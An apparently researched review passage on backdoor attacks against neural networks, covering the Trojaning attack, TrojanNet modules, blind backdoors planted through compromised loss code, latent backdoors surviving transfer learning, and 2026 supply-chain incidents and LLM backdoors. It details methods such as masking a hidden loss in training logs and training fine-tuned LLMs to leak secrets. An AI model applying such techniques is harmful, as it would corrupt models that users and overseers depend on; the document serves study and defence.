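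| Sentence attitude | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The trigger for speech was a short hissing noise, and the trigger for sentences was a sequence of five words in a 64-word text. The fifth network steered a car in a simulator, and its trigger was a billboard by the road. Without the billboard, the steering error was 0.018 before and after the attack, on a scale where the wheel position runs from −1 to 1. With the billboard in view, the error rose to 0.393, and the car turned right and left the track.

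The face figures in the table differ from the earlier 71.4% and 98.5% because they come from a different set-up, and the attack's results depend heavily on the settings. The success rate on original faces fell from 98.8% with an opaque trigger to 86.8% at 30% transparency and 36.2% at 70%. (The paper's overview gives 70% transparency for the face trigger in the table, but its detailed results suggest it was 30%.) Increasing the trigger from 4% to 10% of the image raised the success rate from 71.5% to 100%, and clean accuracy from 55.2% to 78.0%. A watermark spread across the whole picture worked only 59.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues think much of a thinly spread trigger is lost in layers that pass on only the strongest signal in each region.

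The attack also worked better when it targeted few neurons. With one neuron, clean accuracy was 71.7% and the success rate was 86.8%, but with every neuron in the layer they fell to 62.2% and 53.4%. Layers in the middle of the network worked best, because a neuron near the input responds to only a small part of the picture, and so of the trigger, while choosing a layer near the output leaves too few layers to retrain.

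The success rate on external faces was never below 91% in these tests, even at 70% transparency. This is the relevant figure for an intruder who isn't in the system and wants to pass as someone who is. The success rate on the original data better tests whether the trigger can override a face that the network already recognizes well.

| Network | Making the trigger (minutes) | Reconstructing data (minutes) | Retraining (minutes) |
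|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 12.7 | 5,000 | 218 |
| Speech recognition | 2.9 | 400 | 21 |
| Age recognition | 2.5 | 350 | 61 |
| Sentence attitude | 0.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Driving | 1 | 100 | 2 |

These times are for a laptop without a graphics processor. Reconstructing the face data took about three and a half days, or nearly two minutes per person. The paper's claim that the attack can alter a very complex model within a day is therefore wrong for its largest example, and Liu and colleagues give the time as several days in their conference slides. That is still short compared with the weeks or months they cite for training such a network.

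An altered copy can even look more accurate than the original. Liu and colleagues retrained VGG16, a widely used image classifier, on data that included images from a public benchmark, then tested the network on the same benchmark. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points to 71.0%, and the attack worked on 99% of triggered images. The network had overfitted to the benchmark, but a user comparing published scores might well have preferred it. The researchers did not upload any of these altered networks.

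The backdoor also still had some effect after the network was retrained for a different task. When Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the altered age network to recognise gender, its accuracy was 76.2% on clean images and 56.0% on triggered ones. An unaltered network retrained in the same way scored 76.7% and 74.8%. As with the Swedish signs in BadNets, the trigger still caused errors but no longer produced the attacker's chosen answer.

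### Whether this compromises training

As Liu and colleagues write, their approach doesn't need to compromise the original training process. The owner's data, code and published weights were all clean. But the attacker produces the altered copy through a second round of training that resembles BadNets. Half of the images in that round have a trigger and usually a false label.

Existing classifications reflect this ambiguity. Jia and colleagues count malicious fine-tuning among the ways to compromise a classifier's training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists direct attacks on a model's weights separately from data poisoning, but elsewhere it treats fine-tuning an existing model on poisoned data as data poisoning, so the Trojaning attack fits both categories.

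The attack seems best described as compromising the training of the copy but not that of the original. Someone investigating a suspicious model would therefore find nothing wrong in the owner's data, code and training records, but comparing the two sets of weights would reveal the change. The attack still belongs with the conventional backdoor attacks, because the user runs the classifier that the attacker altered, not one built on an altered encoder.

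### Adding a module and leaving the weights alone

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) leave the finished classifier without retraining and add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides it. Gu and colleagues had excluded adding a second network in their rules for BadNets.

Their module, TrojanNet, has four layers of eight neurons and looks at a fixed patch of 4×4 pixels. A trigger is a pattern in which 5 of these 16 pixels are 0 and the rest are 1, so there are $\binom{16}{5} = 4{,}368$ possible triggers. Tang and colleagues train the module to recognise them and to output only zeros for anything else, including random patches of photographs. The attack is "training-free" only in the sense that the original classifier needs no training. A final layer then combines the module's output with the classifier's:

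$$y = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\alpha\, y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{origin}}}{\tau}\right)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Tang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7 and $\tau$ to 0.1. If the original classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 1 and the module gives its target, "speed limit", a probability of 1, the stop sign scores 3 and the speed limit scores 7, so the combined model predicts a speed limit. Without a trigger, the module adds nothing to the scores, and the order of the classes doesn't change.

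The probabilities do change, however. If both outputs are probabilities, as Tang and colleagues describe them, a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign that once gave its answer a probability of 100% would now give it about 32%. A user who checked confidence as well as accuracy might notice.

The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images in four tasks, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. In the largest test, each of the 1,000 classes of an ImageNet classifier had its own trigger. Adding the module takes a few seconds. On the three tasks where Tang and colleagues also ran the Trojaning attack, its success rate was 99.5% to 100%, and it lowered clean accuracy by 0.16 to 1.4 points. To save time, they gave it real training images instead of reconstructed ones, so these figures don't measure how well the attack works in its original form.

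Neural Cleanse and a second detector flagged the BadNets and Trojaning networks but missed TrojanNet. But anyone who reads the network's definition can see the extra branch. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* leaves architectural changes out of its tests for this reason. Most networks follow well-known published designs, so a supplier would have to justify any departure from them.

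### Altered models in public repositories

The TrojAI programme took seriously the threat that someone could download a model from a site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, fine-tune it to add a backdoor, and upload it again under a similar name. But when researchers ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, and the programme's report states that hidden triggers aren't currently being seen in the wild. Most known cases of tampering are demonstrations or fairly crude. Some malicious uploads run harmful code on the user's computer, but they don't rely on a hidden trigger.

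Repositories do little to look for altered weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face is the only major repository with built-in scanners. The study tested those scanners on files that exploit the user's software as it loads a model. Liu and colleagues' method changes only the classifier's weights and adds no such exploit, so even a scanner that passed these tests might miss it.

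A checksum isn't enough either, because one supplied with an altered model only confirms that the user has received the altered model (Tanveer, 2026, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*). Comparing the weights with a trusted copy of the original is more useful, and the TrojAI programme found backdoors much easier to detect when it could examine how a fine-tuned model differed from its source. A user with a trusted copy could use that instead, so the comparison matters most when the altered version offers something extra, such as a higher benchmark score. In that case, though, some of the weights should differ even without a backdoor.

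The differences can also be tiny. Tanveer added a backdoor to a language model in under six minutes by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002%). The backdoor only made the model print a short marker, so the result isn't directly comparable to taking over a classifier.

Without the original classifier, the evidence is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest checking a classifier's mistakes on clean images. The unaltered face network spread its mistakes almost evenly over the 2,622 people, whereas a large share of the altered network's mistakes were misidentifications as the target. This check needs only labelled clean images, but a classifier can favour one class for reasons other than a backdoor. Tanveer's scanner, which can work without a reference copy, flagged four of five altered language models as backdoored. It rated the fifth "suspicious", along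 with all 17 clean models, so it couldn't rule out a backdoor in any of them.

A working trigger doesn't prove that someone tampered with a model. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 downloaded models that they took to be clean. They found 315 "natural" backdoors, which nobody had planted, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a VGG16 network from the official PyTorch site assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to one class. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315.

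## Blind backdoors: compromised training code

Liu and colleagues' attacker retrains a classifier that someone else has already trained. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed an attack that happens earlier, through the training software. Their attacker alters one part of a shared code library. A company that later uses the library to train a classifier gets a model with a backdoor, even though it trains on its own pictures and its own computers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov posted their paper in 2020 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2021.

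### What the attacker can't see

The attacker alters only the library's loss computation, not the network design, the optimizer (which updates the weights after each batch) or any other part. They know what the library is for, what sort of data its users have and which network designs are likely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the victim's images, can't follow the training run and doesn't get the resulting model. As Gao and colleagues point out, the attacker doesn't even learn how accurate the model is.

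A blind attacker never sees the trained model, so they have to make every choice in advance. They cannot adjust the attack after inspecting what a network has learned, as Nguyen and Tran did when they added WaNet's noise mode.

Training in-house on trusted data protects a company against poisoned images and dishonest cloud services, but not against compromised training code. The poisoned images exist only in memory while a batch is processed, so an inspector could check every stored image and label before and after training and find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues, in their overview of backdoor attacks, note that many industries train on their own premises with private data. These companies seemed safe under earlier threat models, which assumed an attacker who could reach the data or the training environment. Gao and colleagues consider code poisoning the attack surface with the widest set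 of victims, because it tampers with low-level code that many developers share.

The hard part for the attacker is getting the code into the library. The popular PyTorch collections described earlier didn't test the value of the loss because it depends on the hardware and on random choices during training, so developers have no single correct number to test against. Testing whether the model learns its ordinary task wouldn't help either, since the attacker designs the extra loss to leave ordinary training intact. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe manual code review as the only defence that open-source frameworks had at the time, and many companies use private copies of these frameworks with unknown review procedures.

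### Poisoned images made during training

For each batch of images $x$ with labels $y$, the compromised code first computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$, where $m$ stands for the main task. It then makes its own poisoned batch with two short functions. The function $\mu$ adds the trigger to the images, and $\nu$ replaces the labels. The loss on this second batch is the backdoor loss:

$$\ell_{m^*} = \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(\mu(x)),\, \nu(y)\big)$$

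The code returns a weighted average of the two losses:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}, \qquad \alpha_0+\alpha_1 = 1, \quad \alpha_0,\alpha_1 \ge 0$$

From here on, the training program treats the number like any other loss, so the victim's own untouched optimizer installs the backdoor.

For a patch trigger, $\mu$ stamps the patch and $\nu$ always returns the target class, which gives the same kind of poisoned example as BadNets. But $\nu$ can also compute the new label from the old one, which allows more elaborate backdoors. In some experiments, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add a third loss that penalises the signs a particular detector looks for.

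### Balancing the two losses

In the blind attack, the weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ determine how much the backdoor counts in the total loss, as the number of poisoned copies does in BadNets. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the network doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, clean accuracy falls and the victim may notice. An attacker who controls the training can try several settings and keep the best one, but a blind attacker can't do this because they don't see the results.

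Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, explain that a weighted sum of losses with fixed weights makes sense only if the tasks don't compete. Otherwise the developer has to search through many weightings, which takes a lot of computation. The main and backdoor tasks compete directly, because one trains the network to label a picture of a dog "dog" and the other trains it to label nearly the same picture something else.

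The attack code therefore works out the weights while the model trains, using the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA). It calculates a separate gradient for each loss and looks for the weighted average of the two gradients that has the least norm, meaning the shortest length. With $g_m$ for the gradient of the main loss, $g_b$ for that of the backdoor loss and $\alpha$ for the weight on the main task, the algorithm solves

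$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\; \big\|\alpha\, g_m + (1-\alpha)\, g_b\big\|^2$$

Sener and Koltun give the solution for two tasks:

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_b - g_m)\cdot g_b}{\|g_b - g_m\|^2}$$

If this comes out below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and for the current batch $g_m = (1, 2)$ and $g_b = (3, -4)$. Both losses fall if the first weight decreases. The second weight is where the tasks conflict, because decreasing it lowers the main loss and increasing it lowers the backdoor loss. The combined gradient is

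$$\alpha(1,2) + (1-\alpha)(3,-4) = (3-2\alpha,\; 6\alpha-4)$$

and its squared length is $(3-2\alpha)^2 + (6\alpha-4)^2 = 40\alpha^2 - 60\alpha + 25$. This is smallest at $\alpha = 60/80 = 0.75$. The formula gives the same answer, since $g_b - g_m = (2,-6)$, the top of the fraction is $2\times3 + 6\times4 = 30$, and the bottom is $4+36 = 40$. The combined gradient is then $(1.5,\, 0.5)$.

To see the effect of a short step against the combined gradient, multiply that gradient by each task's own gradient, component by component, and add up. For the main task this is $1\times1.5 + 2\times0.5 = 2.5$, and for the backdoor $3\times1.5 - 4\times0.5 = 2.5$. With a step size of 0.01, both losses fall by about 0.025. Other weightings do worse on one task or the other:

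| Weight on main task | Combined gradient | Squared length | Change in main loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1.2, 1.4) | 3.4 | −0.040 | +0.020 |
| 0.75 (MGDA) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.5 | (2.0, −1.0) | 5.0 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 0.4 | (2.2, −1.6) | 7.4 | +0.010 | −0.130 |

Equal weights here would put the whole step into the backdoor, and the network would learn nothing about the main task. No fixed weight is safe for long, either. If the two gradients swapped in a later batch, the best weight would be 0.25, and keeping it at 0.75 would make the network unlearn the backdoor.

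Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, gave a general way to construct a direction that lowers all the losses, and proved that the method converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where no such direction exists. This doesn't guarantee that the finished model will be accurate on both tasks, because such a point may be a poor solution, and the proof assumes exact gradients, whereas each training batch gives only an estimate.

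Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA with fixed weights on a model that reads two-digit numbers. The backdoored model was 96.04% accurate on its main task with MGDA and 94.48% accurate with fixed weights. They report an advantage of 3% or more, but these figures differ by 1.56 points, a modest gap on a single easy task. A better reason for a blind attacker to use MGDA is that they have no way to find good fixed weights.

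### ImageNet with three triggers

The first experiments used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs. The backdoor made the network classify every triggered image as "hen". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried three triggers, which were a pattern of nine pixels, a single pixel and a physical object (a toy Android figure). They trained one network from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained network for the others.

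| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-pixel pattern | From scratch | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| Nine-pixel pattern | Fine-tuning | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
| Single pixel | Fine-tuning | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Physical object | Fine-tuning | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |

The single-pixel result is the most striking of these, because in the earlier data poisoning experiments on CIFAR-10, a faint one-pixel trigger needed about five times as much poison as a small patch. The blind attacker doesn't have to limit the amount of poison, since the code can make a triggered copy of any image it processes, as often as training requires.

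The attacker can't put the real toy in the victim's pictures, so the code pastes in a plain green rectangle instead. The researchers then photographed the real toy in a studio to test the backdoor. ImageNet's test pictures don't contain the toy, so the 99% figure presumably comes from pictures with pasted rectangles, and the studio photographs are a separate, much smaller demonstration.

### Switching the model to another task

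The next two backdoors switch the model to a different task, whereas the earlier ones change its answer to the same task. The model for two-digit numbers has 100 possible outputs, from 0 to 99, and reads a picture of a 7 next to a 3 as 73. When the picture contains one pixel pattern, the backdoored version adds the digits and outputs 10. With another pattern, it multiplies them and outputs 21. The attack code can train this behavior without any knowledge of the pictures, because it can calculate the new label from the old one. For example, it can split the label 73 into 7 and 3, then add or multiply them.

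Both backdoors worked about 95% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary reading rose from 95.8% to 96.0%. BadNets' all-to-all attack had already made a network shift each digit by one. Here the network, with its design unchanged, has to recognise two digits and combine them by one of two rules, depending on the trigger.

The other model counts the people in a photograph, and a building manager might use it to measure how full a room is. Its five possible outputs are 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more. The backdoored version still counts people with about 87% accuracy, but when the trigger is present, the same five outputs show which of four chosen people is in the picture, or that none of them is. An attacker who can see the published counts could use them to track those four people, and nobody looking at the counts would have reason to suspect face recognition.

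The model identified the four people correctly 62% of the time. Random guessing among five answers would be right 20% of the time, so the model had learned a good deal, but it would be unreliable for surveillance. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that neither the network nor the data suited the task. Identification also fits the idea of a blind attack less well than the number model's backdoor does, because the code can compute the backdoor loss only if something in the training set, such as the pictures' metadata, reveals who is in each one. The number model's backdoor needs no such information.

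### A trigger that is already in the text

In the last experiment, the main task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor made the model call any review positive if it mentioned Ed Wood, a director with a reputation as the worst of all time. During training, the code replaced a random part of a review with his name and set the label to "positive". The backdoored model called 98% of reviews with the name positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 91%. About half of the reviews are positive, so a clean model would call roughly half of them positive, and the backdoor accounts for somewhat less than half of the answers.

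Ed Wood's name is a semantic trigger, a feature that already occurs in some ordinary inputs and has its own meaning. The attacker doesn't have to modify the input or even know that it exists. If a viewer writes a negative review that mentions Wood, the model classifies it as positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov show several real, unmodified negative reviews that the clean model classifies correctly and the backdoored model doesn't. Few reviews in the test set mention Wood, though, so most of the evidence for the 98% figure presumably comes from reviews into which the researchers inserted his name.

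The same property makes semantic triggers a little easier to find by accident, because a name can appear in a clean test set while a white square never does. If the attacker chooses a common name, the backdoor will lower clean accuracy, and a tester who looks at the mistakes may notice that they share the name. A rare name is safer for the attacker but affects fewer reviews, which may be enough to promote one film or protect one politician.

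Semantic triggers don't require compromised code. A contributor of labelled reviews could plant the same trigger by mislabelling reviews that mention Ed Wood. But compromised code can create as many examples as the attack requires, even if the victim's data never mentions him.

### The cost in time and memory

An ordinary training step runs one forward pass to process the batch and one backward pass to calculate the gradient. The attack adds a forward pass for the poisoned batch and two backward passes for the gradients that MGDA needs. A backward pass usually takes longer than a forward one, as Sener and Koltun note, so an attacked batch takes more than two and a half times the computation of a clean one. It also uses more memory, because the program stores a record of each forward pass until the backward pass is over.

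Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduce the attack's extra computation by running it only when the model has nearly finished learning its main task, or only on some of the batches, and by reusing weights that MGDA has already found. For the ImageNet network trained from scratch, they started the attack only after the loss had fallen below 2. If the code attacked one batch in ten, the extra computation would be 15% to 20% of the total. A team that trains the same model every day could notice a slowdown of that size, but a team training a model for the first time has no earlier run to compare it with.

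### Checking the computational graph

A user can also check directly for the extra forward pass by inspecting the computational graph. The training framework builds this graph while the network processes a batch, recording every operation between the input and the loss, and later uses it to calculate the gradient. In clean training, the graph has one path through the network. The blind attack adds a second path for the poisoned batch, which joins the clean batch's path where the code combines the losses.

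Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose that an expert build the graph from clean code, examine it, and sign it cryptographically. The developers publish the signed graph with the model's code, and the training program checks that the actual graph matches it exactly. Counting the loss functions in the graph isn't enough, because the attacker's code can compute a loss without calling the standard function. The program also has to check the graph at every step, since an attack on a fraction of the batches can be just as effective.

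The check depends on the attacker being able to change only the loss computation, and not the optimizer, the checking program or the signed graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say they know of no efficient way to train in a backdoor without changing the graph and still keep the model accurate. That seems optimistic, because the graph records the operations but not the images that go through them. The check therefore appears to offer little protection against code that swaps some clean images for mislabelled ones before the ordinary forward pass. Such an attack would give up MGDA, but the BadNets results suggest that simple backdoors don't need it.

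### Attacks on machine-learning packages in 2026

Events in 2026 largely settled the main doubt about the blind attack in 2020, which was whether anyone could get malicious code into a popular machine-learning library. The closest case involves PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models. According to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malicious code that appeared to harvest credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, reports that the hidden code ran as soon as a developer imported the library.

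In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, for the second time that year. The package has about 23 million downloads a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The attackers used one project engineer's account to change the release process, a second engineer's to approve the release, and a third's to delete the records. A blind attack relies on getting past human review, and here the attackers supplied the approval themselves. The malicious version was on the main Python package index for less than two hours.

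In November, two releases of Microsoft's official framework for building AI agents contained a credential stealer (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, 2026). The framework kept working as usual while the stealer ran in the background.

All three attacks stole credentials, and none of these accounts describes a backdoored model. Only PyTorch Lightning is a training framework, but the malicious code in the other two packages ran every time Python started, even if the user's program never loaded the package. It could therefore have altered the loss computation of any training program in the same Python environment. An attacker can use stolen credentials immediately, but benefits from a blind backdoor only if someone trains a model, deploys it, and leaves the attacker able to exploit its mistakes. Code that steals credentials also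 has to send them out, which security companies can detect. Altering a loss computation doesn't require sending anything, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for theft.

The graph check relies on the assumption that the attacker can reach only the loss computation. The attacks could break this assumption, because code that runs whenever Python starts could alter the optimizer or switch off the check.

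### Later laboratory attacks through code

The evidence that malicious code can put hidden behaviour into a model still comes from laboratories. The most direct recent example is *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Many published language models come with code that users must run to load them. In this attack, that code contains a hidden training task. When a company fine-tunes the model on private documents, the code searches them for secrets such as access keys and trains the model to repeat each one in response to a particular query. The attacker sees neither the documents nor the training run, but later sends those queries to the company's public service to retrieve the secrets.

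With a common fine-tuning method, the attack recovered over 98% of the planted secrets exactly. The code also hides its extra loss better than the blind attack does. Suppose the main loss is 0.2, the hidden loss is 1.0, and the blind attack gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The logged loss would be 0.4. Li, Zhou and colleagues' code returns 0.2 because it adds the hidden loss and then subtracts the same value. It blocks the gradient of the subtracted copy, so the gradient of the added copy still trains the model. The log isn't identical to that of a clean run, since the hidden task gradually changes the model's weights and so affects the main loss.

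A signed graph wouldn't necessarily help here, because the attacker is the model's author, who is also the person most likely to publish the graph. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied with the model, which gives a malicious author an opportunity to attack. They also cite a survey that found over 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms, none of which isolates it from the rest of the user's system.

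Some code poisoning leaves what a model learns unchanged. In *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024), a malicious server alters the training code it sends to participants so that it can reconstruct their private data. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image-generating models through the software that supplies their random numbers, without changing the weights. Replacing that software with a clean copy should end the attack.

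A blind backdoor is harder to remove than the code that created it, because it is stored in the trained model's weights. OSV advised users of the malicious PyTorch Lightning releases to change their credentials, rebuild their systems and go back to version 2.6.1. If those releases had altered the loss computation to add a backdoor, these steps would have protected future models, but models already trained with the releases would still have had the backdoor.

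## Latent backdoors: from a teacher classifier to its students

A popular pre-trained classifier could spread a backdoor to many companies, but only if the backdoor survives each company's retraining for its own task. In the BadNets test on Swedish signs, the trigger still caused mistakes after retraining, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the classifier gave. Yao, Li and colleagues found a way for the attacker to keep that choice, which they described in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019). They presented the attack at the CCS security conference later that year under the title *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*.

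The attacker plants a backdoor in the teacher classifier for a class that the published version lacks. The backdoor stays latent until someone retrains the teacher into a student classifier that includes this class. Yao and colleagues give the example, in their conference slides, of a doctoral student whose department plans to install face recognition. She plants a backdoor for her adviser's face in a public teacher, waits for the department to build its system from that teacher, and then uses the trigger to pass as her adviser and approve her own thesis.

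### What the attacker assumes about the student

The user replaces the teacher's last layer, freezes the first $K$ layers and trains the rest. Tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested training only the last layer.

The attacker never sees the student's data or training and has to guess which layers the user will freeze. The guess is easier because the publisher of a teacher usually recommends which layers to freeze, and in this attack the publisher is the attacker.

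The attacker also needs pictures of the target class. Yao (2020), in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, notes that these are often public. Any classifier of American traffic signs will include stop signs, and a company's employees may have photographs on LinkedIn.

### Planting the backdoor

The attacker starts with a clean teacher and takes these steps:

1. Replace the teacher's last layer with one that includes the target class, and retrain the teacher on pictures of that class and of other classes from a similar task.
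2. Choose a layer $K_t$ and the trigger's shape and position. Then search for the trigger colours that bring the features of triggered pictures at layer $K_t$ closest to those of the target class.
3. Change the teacher's weights to bring these features closer still.
4. Put the teacher's original last layer back, which removes the target class from its outputs.
5. Publish the teacher with the advice to freeze at least the first $K_t$ layers.

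The third step minimises a combined loss for each training picture $x$ with correct label $y$:

$$J(\theta; x, y) = \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\Big(F_\theta^{K_t}\big(A(x,m,\Delta)\big),\; \phi_\theta\Big)$$

The first term is the classification loss on the clean picture, which keeps the teacher accurate. In the second term, $A(x,m,\Delta)$ is the picture with the trigger $\Delta$ stamped on it through the mask $m$, and $F_\theta^{K_t}$ gives its features at layer $K_t$. The vector $\phi_\theta$ represents the target class at the same layer. $D$ is the mean squared difference between these features and $\phi_\theta$, so $\phi_\theta$ is the average of the target pictures' features. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term.

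The second term contains no label. This attack ties the trigger to features that the student will reuse, whereas BadNets ties it to an output, which transfer learning discards.

Yao and colleagues write that restoring the last layer lets the teacher pass a normal inspection, but their tables give only the students' accuracy. In their face experiment, the attacker takes a teacher that recognises about 2,600 people and retrains it on pictures of 31 of them plus the target. In the iris experiment, the attacker retrains the same face recogniser on pictures of eyes. The old last layer may not fit the altered features well, so a user who tested the teacher on its original task might notice a loss of accuracy.

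### How an honest student acquires the backdoor

Suppose layer $K_t$ has only two outputs, and the attacker's target is Ana, an employee of a company that will later build a student. Two photographs of Ana have the features $(4.5, 1.5)$ and $(5.5, 0.5)$, so their average is $\phi_\theta = (5, 1)$. An outsider's face has the features $(1, 4)$. Adding the optimised trigger moves it to $(2, 3)$, and the squared difference from Ana's average is $(3^2 + 2^2)/2 = 6.5$. The attacker then changes the weights until the triggered face has the features $(4.8, 1.2)$, which reduces the difference to 0.04. The face without the trigger stays at $(1, 4)$.

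The company now freezes these layers and trains a new last layer to tell Ana from her colleague Boris, whose features are $(1, 5)$. The new layer's weights start at zero, so it gives each person a probability of 50%. The gradient step from one clean picture of each person is proportional to $0.5 \times (5,1) - 0.5 \times (1,5) = (2, -2)$. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are $(1, -1)$, so Ana's score is the first feature minus the second.

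| Picture | Features | Score for Ana | Probability of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (5, 1) | 4 | 98.2% |
| Boris | (1, 5) | −4 | 1.8% |
| Outsider | (1, 4) | −3 | 4.7% |
| Outsider with trigger, before the weight change | (2, 3) | −1 | 26.9% |
| Outsider with trigger, after the weight change | (4.8, 1.2) | 3.6 | 97.3% |

The company used only clean, correctly labelled pictures, and the better its classifier recognises Ana, the more reliably the trigger works. Yao and colleagues make the same argument for networks of any size. If the student's first $K_t$ layers stay frozen, its later layers receive nearly the same input from a triggered picture as from a real picture of the target, so they should give nearly the same output however they are trained. This isn't strictly guaranteed, because a class boundary could run between two nearby inputs.

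### Results on four tasks

The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner covering 4% of the picture. Yao and colleagues tested it on pictures from outside the student's classes, such as German signs shown to a classifier of American signs. They report that the trigger worked equally well on the student's own test pictures.

| Student's task | Teacher's task | Target pictures | Attack success | Student accuracy | Accuracy with a clean teacher |
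|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 | Digits 0–4 | 45 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| American traffic signs | German traffic signs | 50 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces of 65 public figures | Faces of other people | 45 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises of 520 people | Faces | 3 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't compromise the student's accuracy. That holds for three of the tasks, but the face student's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points to 91.8%, which a company might still accept if it had no clean teacher to compare against.

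The attack needed the optimised trigger. On traffic signs, 100 randomly generated triggers all had success rates below 20%. As in the Trojaning attack, the attacker can't choose the trigger's colours.

### How many pictures of the target

When the attacker had one picture of the target class, the average success rate was 92.4% on faces, 78.6% on irises, 70.1% on traffic signs and 46.6% on digits. A clean student with five classes would put about a fifth of the triggered pictures in the target class by chance, so the digit result is weaker than it looks. Yao and colleagues think the attack works better on larger networks because these have more freedom to adjust their features.

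The attacker also needs labelled pictures of other classes, but not many. On faces, four pictures per class gave a 100% success rate, and two gave 93.1%. In a separate test, pictures from 8 of the 31 classes were enough. Jia and colleagues object in their BadEncoder paper that extending the latent attack to self-supervised encoders would require a lot of labelled data from the student's task. These figures suggest that a modest amount of labelled data can be enough when the attacker starts from a good classifier.

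In the experiments described so far, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the student's training data. Yao and colleagues also tried pictures from other sources. With smartphone photographs of American stop signs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time (the paper gives the number of photographs as both 10 and 16). For iris recognition, they cropped the eyes out of five headshots found online, and the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time against a student trained on eight volunteers' own photographs. These tests show that the attacker can use ordinary pictures of the target, but the paper describes no test with a physical trigger.

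An attacker can also plant backdoors for several possible targets in one teacher and wait to see which becomes useful. Yao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who targets the likely candidates before a presidential election. With ten online headshots per politician, the attack's success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

### Which layers the student retrains

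The backdoor depends on layer $K_t$ staying frozen during student training. In the 16-layer face network, the attacker used layer 14. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when student training froze the first 14 or 15 layers, but the success rate fell to 0% when layer 14 was retrained. This is probably because retraining moves the features of the target class, and no clean picture contains the trigger, so nothing in the student's loss makes the triggered features move with them.

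An attacker would therefore prefer an early layer, but Yao and colleagues couldn't get this to work well. Early convolutional layers have very large outputs (about 25,000 numbers in the face network), and the optimisation often failed to converge. In all four tasks, the earliest layer that worked well was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer after it. They suggest that an attacker with more data and computing power might be able to use an earlier layer.

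Most users choose transfer learning because they lack data, so they can't simply retrain every layer. In the face experiment, accuracy fell as the student retrained more layers on the same pictures. Yao and colleagues propose that a cautious user run the attack on the downloaded teacher to find the earliest layer where the attack works, then retrain from that layer onwards.

### Making a feature extractor misread one picture

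A year earlier, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers through a shared feature extractor in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*. Their attacker wants the classifier to assign a chosen class to one particular picture, such as a certain patient's skin lesion. The attack has no pattern to stamp on other pictures, so it works only on the chosen picture and slightly noisy versions of it.

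The attacker needs the chosen picture and one reference picture from the target class, but none of the victim's data. To find the features that matter most to each picture, they make noisy copies of it and divide each feature's average over the copies by its standard deviation. A feature with an average of 4 and a deviation of 0.5 scores 8. The attacker then adjusts the weights that move the chosen picture's important features towards those of the reference picture, but leaves alone any that would greatly disturb the reference picture's own features.

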